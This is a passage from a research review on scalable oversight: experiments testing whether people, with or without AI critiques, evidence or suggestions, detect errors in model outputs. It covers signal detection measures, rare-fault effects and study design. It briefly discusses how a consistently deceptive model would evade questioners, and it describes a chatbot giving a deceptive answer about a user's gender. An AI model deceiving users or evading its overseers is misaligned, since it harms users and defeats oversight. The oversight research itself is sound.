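In 20 of the 72 successes, the participant contributed little, because the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation and stuck to it. In 40, the participant drew contradictions out of the model, combined several pieces of information, or did both. This took real investigation, but it depended on the model contradicting itself. Questioners would find much less evidence of error if the model were consistently mistaken or good at deceiving people.

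Reading both arguments made people less willing to follow the model. On average, conversation multiplied the odds participants gave to the model's answer by about five if they had read no arguments, and by about three if they had read both. People who had read both arguments were also more accurate when the model was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that analysis, and the improvement in overall accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. The preprint's summary mentions the benefit, but the 2026 version treats the study as preliminary and reports only overall accuracy.

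The study also shows that the model's own score can depend on how researchers question it. They gave GPT-3.5 each participant's conversation as an example and told it to imitate the person's strategy on 72 new questions. The best example, from a participant whose long conversations led the model to reconsider its answers, raised accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. Part of the rise is probably luck, because this was the best of many attempts, but the result suggests that asking a model directly does not always produce its most accurate answers.

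### Study 2: checking the answer online

People in Study 1 spent a median of about seven minutes on each question and had no outside sources to consult. The main experiment gave participants more time and access to the web. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom who had already completed a small version of the task. Each worked through 48 questions on the same four subjects over several weeks and was paid at least $840.

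Participants first gave their own probabilities. They then read an answer by GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions, and revised their probabilities. The instructions described these answers as "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Participants then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, and gave a final verdict. Everyone therefore had open consultancy and a search engine. Half also received six suggestions from GPT-4 for checking its answer, such as looking up the exact meaning of a Lojban word.

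The suggestions did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without them (p = .19). A rough calculation from the published figures gives an effect between 3 points worse and 1 point better, so a useful benefit on these questions is unlikely. Neither group did better than it would have by accepting every answer, although each person had spent about 16 hours on research.

The first 67 participants did slightly worse with the suggestions (72%) than without them (74%). The remaining 39, who could earn $15 for each correct answer and had somewhat different instructions, showed no difference. This second group was also smaller, so the difference between the groups may not mean much.

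Poor suggestions partly explain the result. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among the suggestions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. This was therefore a fair test of these suggestions, but it provides little evidence about the effect of good ones.

The preprint also describes ten people who searched the web without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else. Two of them scored about 88% and 90%, higher than all 106 main participants, and two scored only 50% and 58%. The researchers did not assign this group at random, and an average from ten people could easily be off by 8 or 9 points. Still, the result raises the possibility that the AI's answer added nothing to what people could find for themselves, which comparing the two main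 groups could not have shown.

### Growing surer of a wrong answer

Reading GPT-4's answer made participants more confident in it. Their own research, which was supposed to expose wrong answers, then raised their confidence further on average, even when the answer was wrong. The research was still of some use, because confidence rose more for right answers than for wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. Participants often became more confident because they had found nothing that contradicted the AI. One of them wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

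Some increase in confidence after a fruitless search is reasonable. Suppose a person thinks an answer is 75% likely to be right, and a search would expose 40% of wrong answers. If the search finds nothing, the person should be 83% confident. But if the search exposes an error, confidence should fall to zero, so average confidence across all the wrong answers should fall from 75% to 50%. In the experiment, average confidence in wrong answers rose, so participants must have either overestimated how likely they were to find an error or read what they found as more favourable than it was.

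The experiment can't separate these two explanations, and only the second is confirmation bias in the usual sense. The 12 questions may also have been unusual. GPT-4 could have got them wrong because the easiest material to find points to the wrong answer, and that material would have misled the participants too.

The finding also matters for more elaborate methods such as debate, because a judge may already know or guess which answer the model prefers. Recchia and colleagues recommend testing whether a method still works when this happens, for example by showing judges the model's answer first. They also recommend open consultancy as a comparison, and said they knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten it with human judges and a leading model as the adviser. Their own version of open consultancy was easier to beat than Roger's because they had not trained the adviser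 to be convincing.

### What is left of the 2022 result

In the 2022 accuracy figures, which Recchia and colleagues do not dispute, people working with an unreliable model did better on both tasks than either the people or the model did alone. It is unclear whether the exam result came from people judging the model's answers or from combining their knowledge with the model's.

Even there, participants showed some sign of judging the model's answers rather than accepting every one they didn't know. They told Bowman and colleagues that they had learned to trust the model on historical facts and definitions but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. These are participants' own accounts, though, and nobody has measured how much of the improvement came from such habits.

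The reading result is harder to explain away. Participants asked the assistant for quotations and looked them up in the story, or searched the text for a name it had mentioned, so they could check a claim in seconds without reading all 5,000 words. The freelancers in Study 2 could search the whole web but often didn't know which page would settle a question about surgery or evidence law, or whether they would understand it.

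Studies 1 and 2 differed from the 2022 experiment in three ways: they used different models, their questions had two options instead of four, and they covered subjects participants knew little about. Their results show that the 2022 improvement does not carry over to every task, but they don't show that it was an error. A closer test would give people the 2022 reading questions and a current model, and compare their results with those of people who accept all the model's answers and people who have only a keyword search.

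## Measuring whether people detect more harm

Help from an AI system can raise judges' overall accuracy while they catch fewer of the model's errors. An experiment that reports only overall accuracy can therefore be misleading, even with the right comparison group.

### How accuracy can rise while detection falls

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Judges accept or reject each answer, some with help from a second model and some without.

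| | Unaided judges | Assisted judges | Accepting every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts on the 80 right answers | 56 (70%) | 76 (95%) | 80 (100%) |
| Correct verdicts on the 20 wrong answers | 10 (50%) | 4 (20%) | 0 (0%) |
| Overall accuracy | 66% | 80% | 80% |

The help raises accuracy by 14 points, but the assisted judges caught only 4 of the model's errors, while the unaided judges caught 10. Accuracy rose only because the assisted judges accepted more of the model's correct answers, and they would have scored just as well by accepting every answer without reading it. A paper that reported only the accuracy in the last row would probably still recommend the help.

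Experimenters can report people's accuracy separately on items the model got right and items it got wrong. The second accuracy matters more for oversight, because people add nothing by agreeing with a right answer. Experimenters still need the first, because a judge who rejected every answer would catch every error.

How much the judges could change also depends on how often the model is wrong. Shi and colleagues, who found that people corrected a model less often with help even when their overall accuracy rose, measure this with two shares of all items:

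opportunity = share of items on which the model is wrong and the judge is right

risk = share of items on which the model is right and the judge is wrong

In the example, opportunity is 10% and risk is 24% for the unaided judges, and both are 4% for the assisted judges. A developer who always followed the judges would gain the opportunity and lose the risk, and so would end up 14 percentage points below the model if the judges were unaided and equal to it if they were assisted.

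But the developer could follow the judges on some items and the model on others. With a perfect rule for choosing between them, accuracy would reach 90% with the unaided judges and only 84% with the assisted judges. These figures are upper limits, since nobody has a perfect rule. The unaided judges add more, despite being less accurate, because their mistakes overlap less with the model's.

The comparison works only if both groups face the same model answers, but a chatbot's answer can change during a conversation. The experimenter should record the advice each judge saw, and also use one fixed set of model answers to decide which items count as "model wrong" for everyone.

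### Better detection or more suspicion

Judges can catch more faults by objecting more often, without getting better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, measures that ability separately from the tendency to object. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

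The theory assumes that every output makes a judge suspicious to some degree, and that faulty outputs do so more on average. The judge objects when the suspicion passes a threshold. An objection to a faulty output is a hit, and an objection to a sound one is a false alarm. Two quantities then describe the judge:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

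The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(90%) is 1.28. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the judge's average suspicion of faulty outputs and of sound ones. The response criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. It is positive when the judge is reluctant to object and negative when the judge objects readily.

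| Judges | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to object | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | +0.22 |
| Quick to object | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Better at telling faulty from sound | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |

A critic that moved judges from the first row to the second would raise their hit rate by ten points without making them better at recognising faults. Telling judges to be more suspicious might have the same effect without a critic.

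*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports on model judges that checked AI-written clinical notes for omissions. The researchers tried to improve the judges in five ways, such as rewording the prompt and taking several votes. Each changed how readily the judges objected, but none made them usefully better at identifying the incomplete notes.

Advice can also shift people's criterion without visibly changing their accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some worked alone, some saw an AI verdict that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with an AI tool that gave no verdict. People who saw a verdict needed less evidence to say that a theme was present; their criterion was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people working alone. People who had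 only the tool showed no significant shift. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups.

The five groups averaged only 58 people, each making 20 judgements, so the study could have missed a modest difference in accuracy. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because people who knew more about the task had a similar criterion to everyone else. This doesn't show that advice changed both groups' criteria by the same amount.

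A shift in a judge's threshold for objecting can be justified. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) calculates different best thresholds for cases with and without an alarm from an automated system, because a fault is more likely after an alarm. Similarly, a judge with a good critic should object more readily when the critic does. The danger is that when the critic doesn't object, judges won't object to faults they would have noticed alone.

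The judges in the first example show why an experiment should report both quantities. Help raised their d′ from 0.52 to 0.80 and their criterion from 0.26 to 1.24. It made them slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but so reluctant to object that they caught fewer errors. If they had help but still rejected 30% of right answers, as they did without it, the theory predicts that they would catch 61% of the wrong ones.

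That prediction assumes the judges examine every answer in the same way. If the unaided judges instead began copying the model on 60% of the items and judged the rest as before, they would catch 20% of the errors and reject 12% of the right answers. Their d′ would fall to 0.33, even though their skill at judging the items they examined had not changed. The time spent on each item can help reveal such copying.

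d′ is also hard to estimate when each judge sees few faulty items. A judge who catches all ten faulty items has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. A common fix replaces 100% with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of faulty items. With ten items, this gives 95%. The resulting d′ is very rough, so an experimenter with few faulty items per person should estimate d′ for the whole group.

### When harms are rare

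Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's outputs are harmful. Judges flag 80% of the harmful ones and correctly pass 90% of the sound ones. For 10,000 outputs, this gives:

| | Harmful | Sound | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Passed | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| All | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 14% of the flagged outputs are harmful. In an experiment where half the outputs were harmful, the same judges would be right about 89% of the outputs they flagged. Halving their false alarms would raise the 14% to about 25%, while increasing their hit rate from 80% to 90% would raise it only to about 16%.

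Overall accuracy is particularly misleading here. These judges are right 90% of the time, while a judge who passed every output would be right 98% of the time. Yet their work is useful if an expert can check what they flag, because the expert would find 160 of the 200 harmful outputs by reading 1,140 outputs instead of 10,000. Breast cancer screening involves a similar trade-off. According to *How one block of trials influences the next*, cancer might be present on 0.5% of screening images, while 5–10% of cases look suspicious enough for more tests. Most of the people called back therefore don't have cancer.

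*Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) reports how accurately people sorted genuine emails from fraudulent ones. Participants were right 82.1% of the time, accepting 25.3% of the fraudulent emails and rejecting 11.2% of the genuine ones. If those rates held where 2% of emails were fraudulent, only about 12% of the rejected emails would be fraudulent. But the rates might not hold, because people often behave differently when what they are looking for is rare.

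### What rarity does to judges

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites later work that found this effect in trained radiologists and airport security staff.

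*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion was 1.8 standard deviations more conservative (95% interval 1.5 to 2.1), but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The criterion shift may be exaggerated, because smaller studies reported larger shifts and the researchers could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

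Some of this shift is reasonable. If 2% of outputs are faulty, there are 49 sound outputs for every faulty one, so a neutral criterion makes sense only if missing a fault is about 49 times as bad as a false alarm. An experimenter who wants judges to stay alert should tell them how serious each kind of mistake is, or set their pay to reflect it.

Inattention may account for much of the rest. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets on either 10% or 50% of trials and attributed the misses mainly to lapses of attention. Such lapses could look like a change of criterion, because someone who has stopped looking will usually report no target.

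Rarity can also make people object more. In *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness*, participants saw fewer clear cases of mental illness as the experiment went on and began to count symptoms they would otherwise have excluded, though the reported effects were small. The direction of the shift seems to depend partly on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger conservative shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Without feedback, people sorting examples into categories sometimes shift the other way. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* tests both effects with medical images.

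These experiments mostly used images, so their percentages don't transfer directly to AI-written text. Checking a long summary for a missing allergy resembles a visual search, so judges would probably miss more omissions if omissions were rare. Deciding whether a reply is manipulative is more like sorting examples into categories, so a judge who rarely sees manipulative replies might start flagging ordinary persuasion as manipulative.

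An experiment in which half the items are faulty can still compare assisted and unaided judges fairly, provided that the lower rate of faults in real work would affect both groups equally. It may not, because assisted judges might stay attentive if the critic comments on a specific sentence in every output but lose focus if it rarely comments. The hit rates are more doubtful than the comparison, and a developer should not assume that judges who caught 80% of faults in such an experiment would catch 80% in real work.

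Testing realistic fault rates requires people to check many outputs. At 2%, a person who checks 50 outputs will see one fault on average. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* used equal numbers of genuine and fraudulent emails, and notes that a realistic mix would have required participants to read far more. An option that requires less reading is to run the main experiment with half the items faulty and a smaller one with 10% faulty, to see whether the help becomes less useful at the lower rate. In both experiments, judges should not find out after each item whether they were right, unless they would also learn this at work.

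A developer might try to counter the effect by adding known faults to the judges' ordinary work. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce misses. Only inserting short periods with frequent targets and feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. The developer would need to check that catching more faults justified the additional false alarms.

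### How many judgements an experiment needs

Suppose unaided judges are right 70% of the time and the experimenter hopes that critiques will raise this to 75%. The usual formula for the number of judgements in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.70 and p₂ is 0.75. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5% when there is no difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The study needs about 1,250 independent judgements per group.

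Fifty people who each judge 25 items would supply 1,250 judgements, but they would not be independent. A careful person tends to be right repeatedly, so the 25th judgement from one person adds less information than a first judgement from someone new. The experimenter can correct for this by multiplying the total by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In this formula, m is the number of judgements per person and ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same person. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 2.2, so each group needs about 2,750 judgements from 110 people. If each person judged 100 items, each group would still need about 74 people. With this correlation, each group needs at least about 62 people, however many items each person judges.

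Reusing items causes the same problem. If 100 people judge the same 20 answers, the experiment provides good evidence about those answers and much less about others. *NEST-Phish* handled both kinds of repetition with a regression that allowed some participants to be more accurate than others and some emails to be harder. If critiques may help on some items and hurt on others, the regression should also let their effect vary by item. For some of their estimates, Shi and colleagues instead repeatedly drew random samples of both participants and items from their data, recalculated the result each time, and used the spread to judge its uncertainty.

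All these numbers are for overall accuracy. Testing whether help raises the share of errors that judges catch from 40% to 50% requires about 385 independent judgements per group, all on items that the model got wrong. Each group therefore needs about 1,900 judgements in total if the model is wrong 20% of the time, and about 19,000 if it is wrong 2% of the time. An experiment can have plenty of data on overall accuracy but far too little to show whether people detect more harm.

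Experimenters who combine verdicts by vote also need to give each group the same number of voters. If judges are each right 60% of the time and err independently, a majority vote of three is right 65% of the time and a majority vote of seven is right 71% of the time. On one dataset, older data gave Shi and colleagues' unaided group about seven verdicts per question, while the assisted groups had about three. The larger panels made assistance falsely appear harmful until the researchers removed the older data.

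### Measuring confidence

When well-calibrated judges say they are 80% sure, they are right 80% of the time. Participants in the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues were overconfident, so they were not well calibrated.

Confidence reports can help a developer decide which verdicts to recheck only if confidence is higher on right verdicts than on wrong ones. Calibration doesn't guarantee this. A judge who is right on 70% of items and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but gives the developer no way to choose between verdicts. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% means that confidence is uninformative. Lowering every report of "90% sure" to 75% may improve calibration, but it doesn't change this measure if the verdicts stay in the same order of confidence.

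Researchers should also report judges' confidence separately for items the model got wrong. If the model is usually right, assistance that makes judges more confident in all their answers will look harmless when results are averaged across all items.

Confidence ratings also let researchers compare detection at several thresholds. Suppose judges rate each output from 1 (certainly sound) to 5 (certainly faulty). Counting only the fives as objections gives one hit rate and one false alarm rate. Counting fours and fives gives higher values for both, and so on down the scale. If the assisted judges catch more faults than the unaided ones at every false alarm rate, they are better at recognising faults, and a difference in suspicion can't explain the result.

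### Choosing the analysis in advance

A researcher who looks at all of these possible measures will often find one that favours the new method. An experiment that compares three kinds of help with no help on seven measures, such as hits, false alarms and confidence, involves 21 tests. If none of the help had an effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level would be 66%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests, so each result would need a p-value below about 0.0024. This is strict when the measures are closely related, as they usually are here, and it makes real effects harder to detect.

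Researchers can avoid much of the problem by preregistering the experiment, which means publishing their plan before they collect data. The plan should name one main measure. A sensible choice is the judges' accuracy on the items the model got wrong, with a limit on how far their accuracy may fall on the items it got right. The plan should also fix the number of judges, the rules for excluding people and items, and what counts as catching a fault.

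Preregistration lets readers see which tests researchers planned, and researchers can still explore their data afterwards. An unplanned finding, such as the one Recchia and colleagues reported about people who read both arguments, is a reason to run another experiment. Plans can also change for good reasons. Shi and colleagues dropped two datasets they had first accepted, one because it was unrealistic and slow to judge and the other because it overlapped with a third dataset. They disclosed this because removing data later can make a result impossible to reproduce.

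## Testing critiques, evidence and other help for a single judge

Researchers have given judges who work alone with one AI assistant many kinds of help, some of which steer the judge towards a verdict more strongly than others. Suppose a chatbot tells a visitor that a museum is free on Sundays, and a judge has to decide whether that is true.

| Form of help | What the judge might see |
|---|---|
| Narrower question | Does the museum charge adults on any Sunday? |
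| Evidence | A line from the museum's price list: "Free entry on the first Sunday of the month" |
| Critique | The answer leaves out that only the first Sunday is free |
| Explanation | Step-by-step reasoning from the price list to a conclusion |
| Verdict with confidence | Inaccurate (85% confident) |

Stronger steering saves the judge more work but exposes them to more of the assistant's mistakes. A judge who gets only the narrower question still has to find and interpret the price list, while one who gets the verdict can finish right away by agreeing with it.

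### Narrower questions

DeepMind gave raters the two mildest forms of help when it trained a chatbot called Sparrow. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) divided good behaviour into 23 rules, such as a ban on threats. They asked raters which reply was better, and also whether a reply broke one particular rule. For factual questions, raters could see passages that Sparrow had found on the web.

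People who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time, and its evidence supported its factual answers 78% of the time. Both figures measure the chatbot's performance, not whether raters catch more faults with a narrow question than with a broad one. Raters still had to read the evidence critically, because it failed to support the answer about one time in five.

Narrow questions help people find a fault only if the questions cover it. Shi and colleagues describe an earlier study by Yuzheng Xu and colleagues, in which a model split tasks into smaller questions for people. This helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The smaller questions covered what a conversation was about but not whether the assistant in it was behaving suspiciously.

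### Critiques and invented faults

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to write critiques by imitating human ones. They tested the critiques on summaries written to answer a question about a longer text. Some summaries had naturally occurring flaws, while people had deliberately written others to mislead.

Evaluators who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than those who didn't, according to Recchia and colleagues. That figure doesn't measure how often a critique led people to object to something sound. Recchia and colleagues also note that the task was fairly simple compared with work that only experts can check. Saunders and colleagues themselves found signs that even large models may have relevant knowledge that does not appear in their critiques.

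OpenAI applied the idea to programming with a model called CriticGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and describe each one, which gave the researchers known bugs for training and testing. They also tested CriticGPT on ChatGPT's own mistakes, and evaluators preferred its comments on these to a human reviewer's in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code.

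CriticGPT sometimes invented faults. A critic that lists more problems usually finds more real ones, but it also lists more imaginary ones, which the reviewer has to rule out.

Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and their reviews contained fewer invented ones. Jain and colleagues cite this as a case where the human–AI team could not outperform the AI alone. That is fair if the aim is to catch as many bugs as possible, but the contractors also removed some of the critic's false alarms, which is an improvement if false alarms matter.

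### Giving people the cases on which the AI is unsure

In Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments, Jain and colleagues first asked which cases people should judge. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict served as the ground truth.

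The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the majority verdict. They measured confidence as the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict.

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. In the first round of experiments, 475 people from Prolific checked them with a search engine but no AI help. The majority verdict of the five or six people who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the same round, which is also below the AI.)

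Replacing the AI with people would therefore have lowered accuracy. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using people's verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest, which the researchers call hybridisation, raised accuracy to 89.3%. The published figures are enough to reproduce this:

1. The AI was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, or about 1,682.
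2. About 169 of those were among the 280 unsure cases (60.5%), so the AI was right on 1,513 of the other 1,638.
3. People were right on about 200 of the 280 (71.3%).
4. The combined total is 1,513 + 200 = 1,713, which is 89.3% of 1,918.

More generally:

gain in accuracy = share of cases given to people × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

Here, that is 14.6% × 10.8 percentage points, or about 1.6 points. The improvement was statistically significant (p = .012), but it took about 1,540 human ratings, five or six for each of the 280 sentences, to add about 30 correct verdicts. That is roughly 50 ratings per additional correct verdict.

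The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so they acknowledge that the gain might be smaller on new sentences. However, a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

A more serious problem for oversight is that more than half of the AI's errors, about 125 of about 236, were in sentences on which it was confident, so nobody would check them under this arrangement. If the AI makes the same mistake on nearly every run, the method treats that as high confidence.

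### Which help people used well

The second round tested whether AI help could make people more accurate on the unsure cases, even though they were already better than the AI on them. Jain and colleagues divided a pool of Prolific workers into ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group had no AI help, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. These are individual people's results on the 280 sentences:

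| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is a calculation from the other two figures in its row.

Evidence without a conclusion helped people when the AI was right and did not reduce their accuracy when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right but made people much less accurate when it was wrong. Overall, people who saw the reasoning and verdicts were not significantly more accurate than people without help.

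Quotations can be useful even when the AI has misunderstood them. In the museum example, the AI might find the right line in the price list but overlook the words "first Sunday" and call the chatbot's claim accurate. The judge may notice the restriction if shown only the quotation, but may repeat the AI's mistake if also shown its confident explanation.

Search results alone left accuracy almost unchanged at 68.7%, so selecting the quotations seems to have mattered too. A verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance (p = .042), but a verdict alone had no statistically significant effect when the AI was wrong. With opposing AI arguments for each verdict, overall accuracy was 64.9%, not significantly different from accuracy with no help.

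The evidence that reasoning and verdicts can mislead people (p < .001) is stronger than the evidence that quotations alone help them (p = .023). The researchers compared nine forms of help with none, and a Bonferroni correction for nine tests would require a p-value below about .006. The quotation result did not meet that threshold, so it needed to be replicated.

People over-relied on the AI despite warnings that its output could be misleading. In a further test, people could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay by reaching 80% accuracy, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong.

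### How practice changed the benefit

Jain and colleagues next repeated the quotation condition with 264 people to get enough ratings of each sentence for a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and combined accuracy rose to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people had no help.

But the 89.3% came from the first round, and anyone who had joined the earlier experiments could take part in this one, so some of the improvement may have come from practice, as the researchers acknowledge. By the third round, individuals with no AI help judged 74.1% of the 280 sentences correctly, almost as many as individuals with quotations had in the repeat (75.1%).

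In the third round, the researchers ran the assisted and unassisted conditions at the same time with the same pool of workers, who by then had more practice. Without assistance, accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped significantly. Showing everything, including the verdicts and confidence score, reduced accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = .004).

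| Who judged the 280 unsure cases (third round) | Combined accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| The AI | 87.7% |
| People without AI help | 90.3% |
| People with search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| People with everything, including verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

Giving people the unsure cases still helped, but almost none of the gain came from the AI assistance. The workers may have learned to find good evidence themselves, so the AI's selection helped them little. But the study did not track how individuals changed, and weaker workers may have been less likely to return. Either way, help that works for newcomers may be useless to experienced raters, so developers should test it again as raters improve.

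### One recommendation or arguments about every option

An assistant can also discuss several possible verdicts without choosing one. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested this on people reporting illegal posts on social media. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users report such posts and give their reasons. A user may know that a post is wrong but not whether the offence is hate speech, incitement or the use of banned symbols.

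The researchers randomly assigned 450 Prolific workers in Germany to three equal groups. Each person saw a mock social media feed with ten harmless posts and two illegal ones, and chose which German law each illegal post broke. One group had no AI help. Another saw a recommended law with a short explanation. The third saw arguments for and against several laws, but no recommendation. In both AI groups, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

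| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended law | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against each law | 82.0% | 74.0% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments about every option were 28 percentage points more accurate than people who saw a single recommendation, even though the researchers had given the wrong law the strongest supporting arguments. When the AI was right, people who saw a single recommendation scored slightly higher, though the difference was not statistically significant. They were also somewhat faster, with a median time of 204 seconds compared with 236. If these accuracy figures held in practice, showing arguments would be the better choice if the AI was wrong on more than about 14% of reports.

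The most damaging errors were plausible ones, in which the AI favoured a law closely related to the right one. Seeing arguments helped more with these errors than with those in which the AI favoured an irrelevant law. This is encouraging for detecting subtle faults, but the experiment doesn't show which part of the design helped, because the single recommendation came already highlighted on the screen and so the two groups differed in more than the arguments they read.

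Although the three groups differed in how well they chose, trained annotators found no reliable difference in the quality of their written explanations. The main accuracy tests compared the two groups that had AI help only with each other, so they show that arguments about every option were safer than one recommendation, but not whether those arguments were better than no help.

### Assistance on eight safety-related tasks

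Shi and colleagues compared assisted judges with unassisted ones on a much wider range of tasks than fact-checking. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Among other things, people had to detect lies by chatbots, decide whether a household robot should refuse an unsafe task, and find signs of sabotage in records of an AI agent's work.

The researchers tested two kinds of assistance:

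- Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggested up to three answers with a short reason for each. The answers appeared in random order, and people could not see how confident the model was in them.
- Gemini 3 Flash divided the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

For each item, the researchers took the most common answer from three people. Overall accuracy hardly moved, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with suggested answers and 64.5% with smaller questions. The results look very different when separated by whether the model, answering the same item independently, was right:

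| | Model wrong: unassisted | Model wrong: assisted | Change when model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answers (Sonnet) | 36.7% | 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Smaller questions (Gemini) | 36.2% | 21.8% | +11.5 points |

Sonnet was wrong on about 35% of the items. Unassisted people answered about 500 of those correctly, but people who saw suggested answers got only about 280 right. Assistance removed more than 40% of the corrections people could have made.

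Some of the losses were directly relevant to safety. On detailed unsafe plans for household robots, people were right 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with suggested answers and 84.9% with smaller questions. But on questions about bias and fairness, both kinds of help raised overall accuracy by more than 30 percentage points.

Offering alternatives did little to protect people from the model's mistakes. When the model's preferred answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, people who chose one of the suggestions picked the right one only 11% of the time in the lie-detection task and 16% of the time in a task about which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. People did not know which answer the model preferred, but the reasons it gave may still have made that answer more convincing.

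In one lie-detection item, a user asked a chatbot which of several statements about eating disorders matched their demographic group. The chatbot chose "statistically less likely", which assumed that the user was male. When the user then asked about their gender, the chatbot said it had no information. All three unassisted people recognised this as deceptive. With suggested answers, two of three people accepted an argument that the chatbot had been truthful, although the suggestions also included the correct interpretation. The researchers picked this example because assistance had a large effect, so it does not show how often suggested answers mislead people.

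In a task about cultural knowledge, smaller questions were meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but Gemini had already answered 96% of these questions. It left none blank in 86.5% of sessions, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

### What the lack of random assignment means

Shi and colleagues ran the conditions in separate Prolific studies in July and August 2026, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. Differences between the groups could therefore come partly from who took part. For example, 11 people made all the unassisted judgements on the 640 robot tasks, while 43 people judged them with the help of smaller questions. The researchers rightly describe the comparisons as observational.

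A simple difference in ability probably doesn't explain the main pattern, though. A weaker group would normally do worse both when the model was right and when it was wrong. With both kinds of assistance, the assisted groups did better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong, as one would expect if they were following its answers. Random assignment would give a much better estimate of the size of the effect.

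The tools also had no web search, although the versions of the models used for comparison could search on two factual datasets. This may help explain why suggested answers lowered people's accuracy by 26.3 points on one of those datasets. An assistant with search might lower accuracy less.

### Why choosing between human and AI answers gained little

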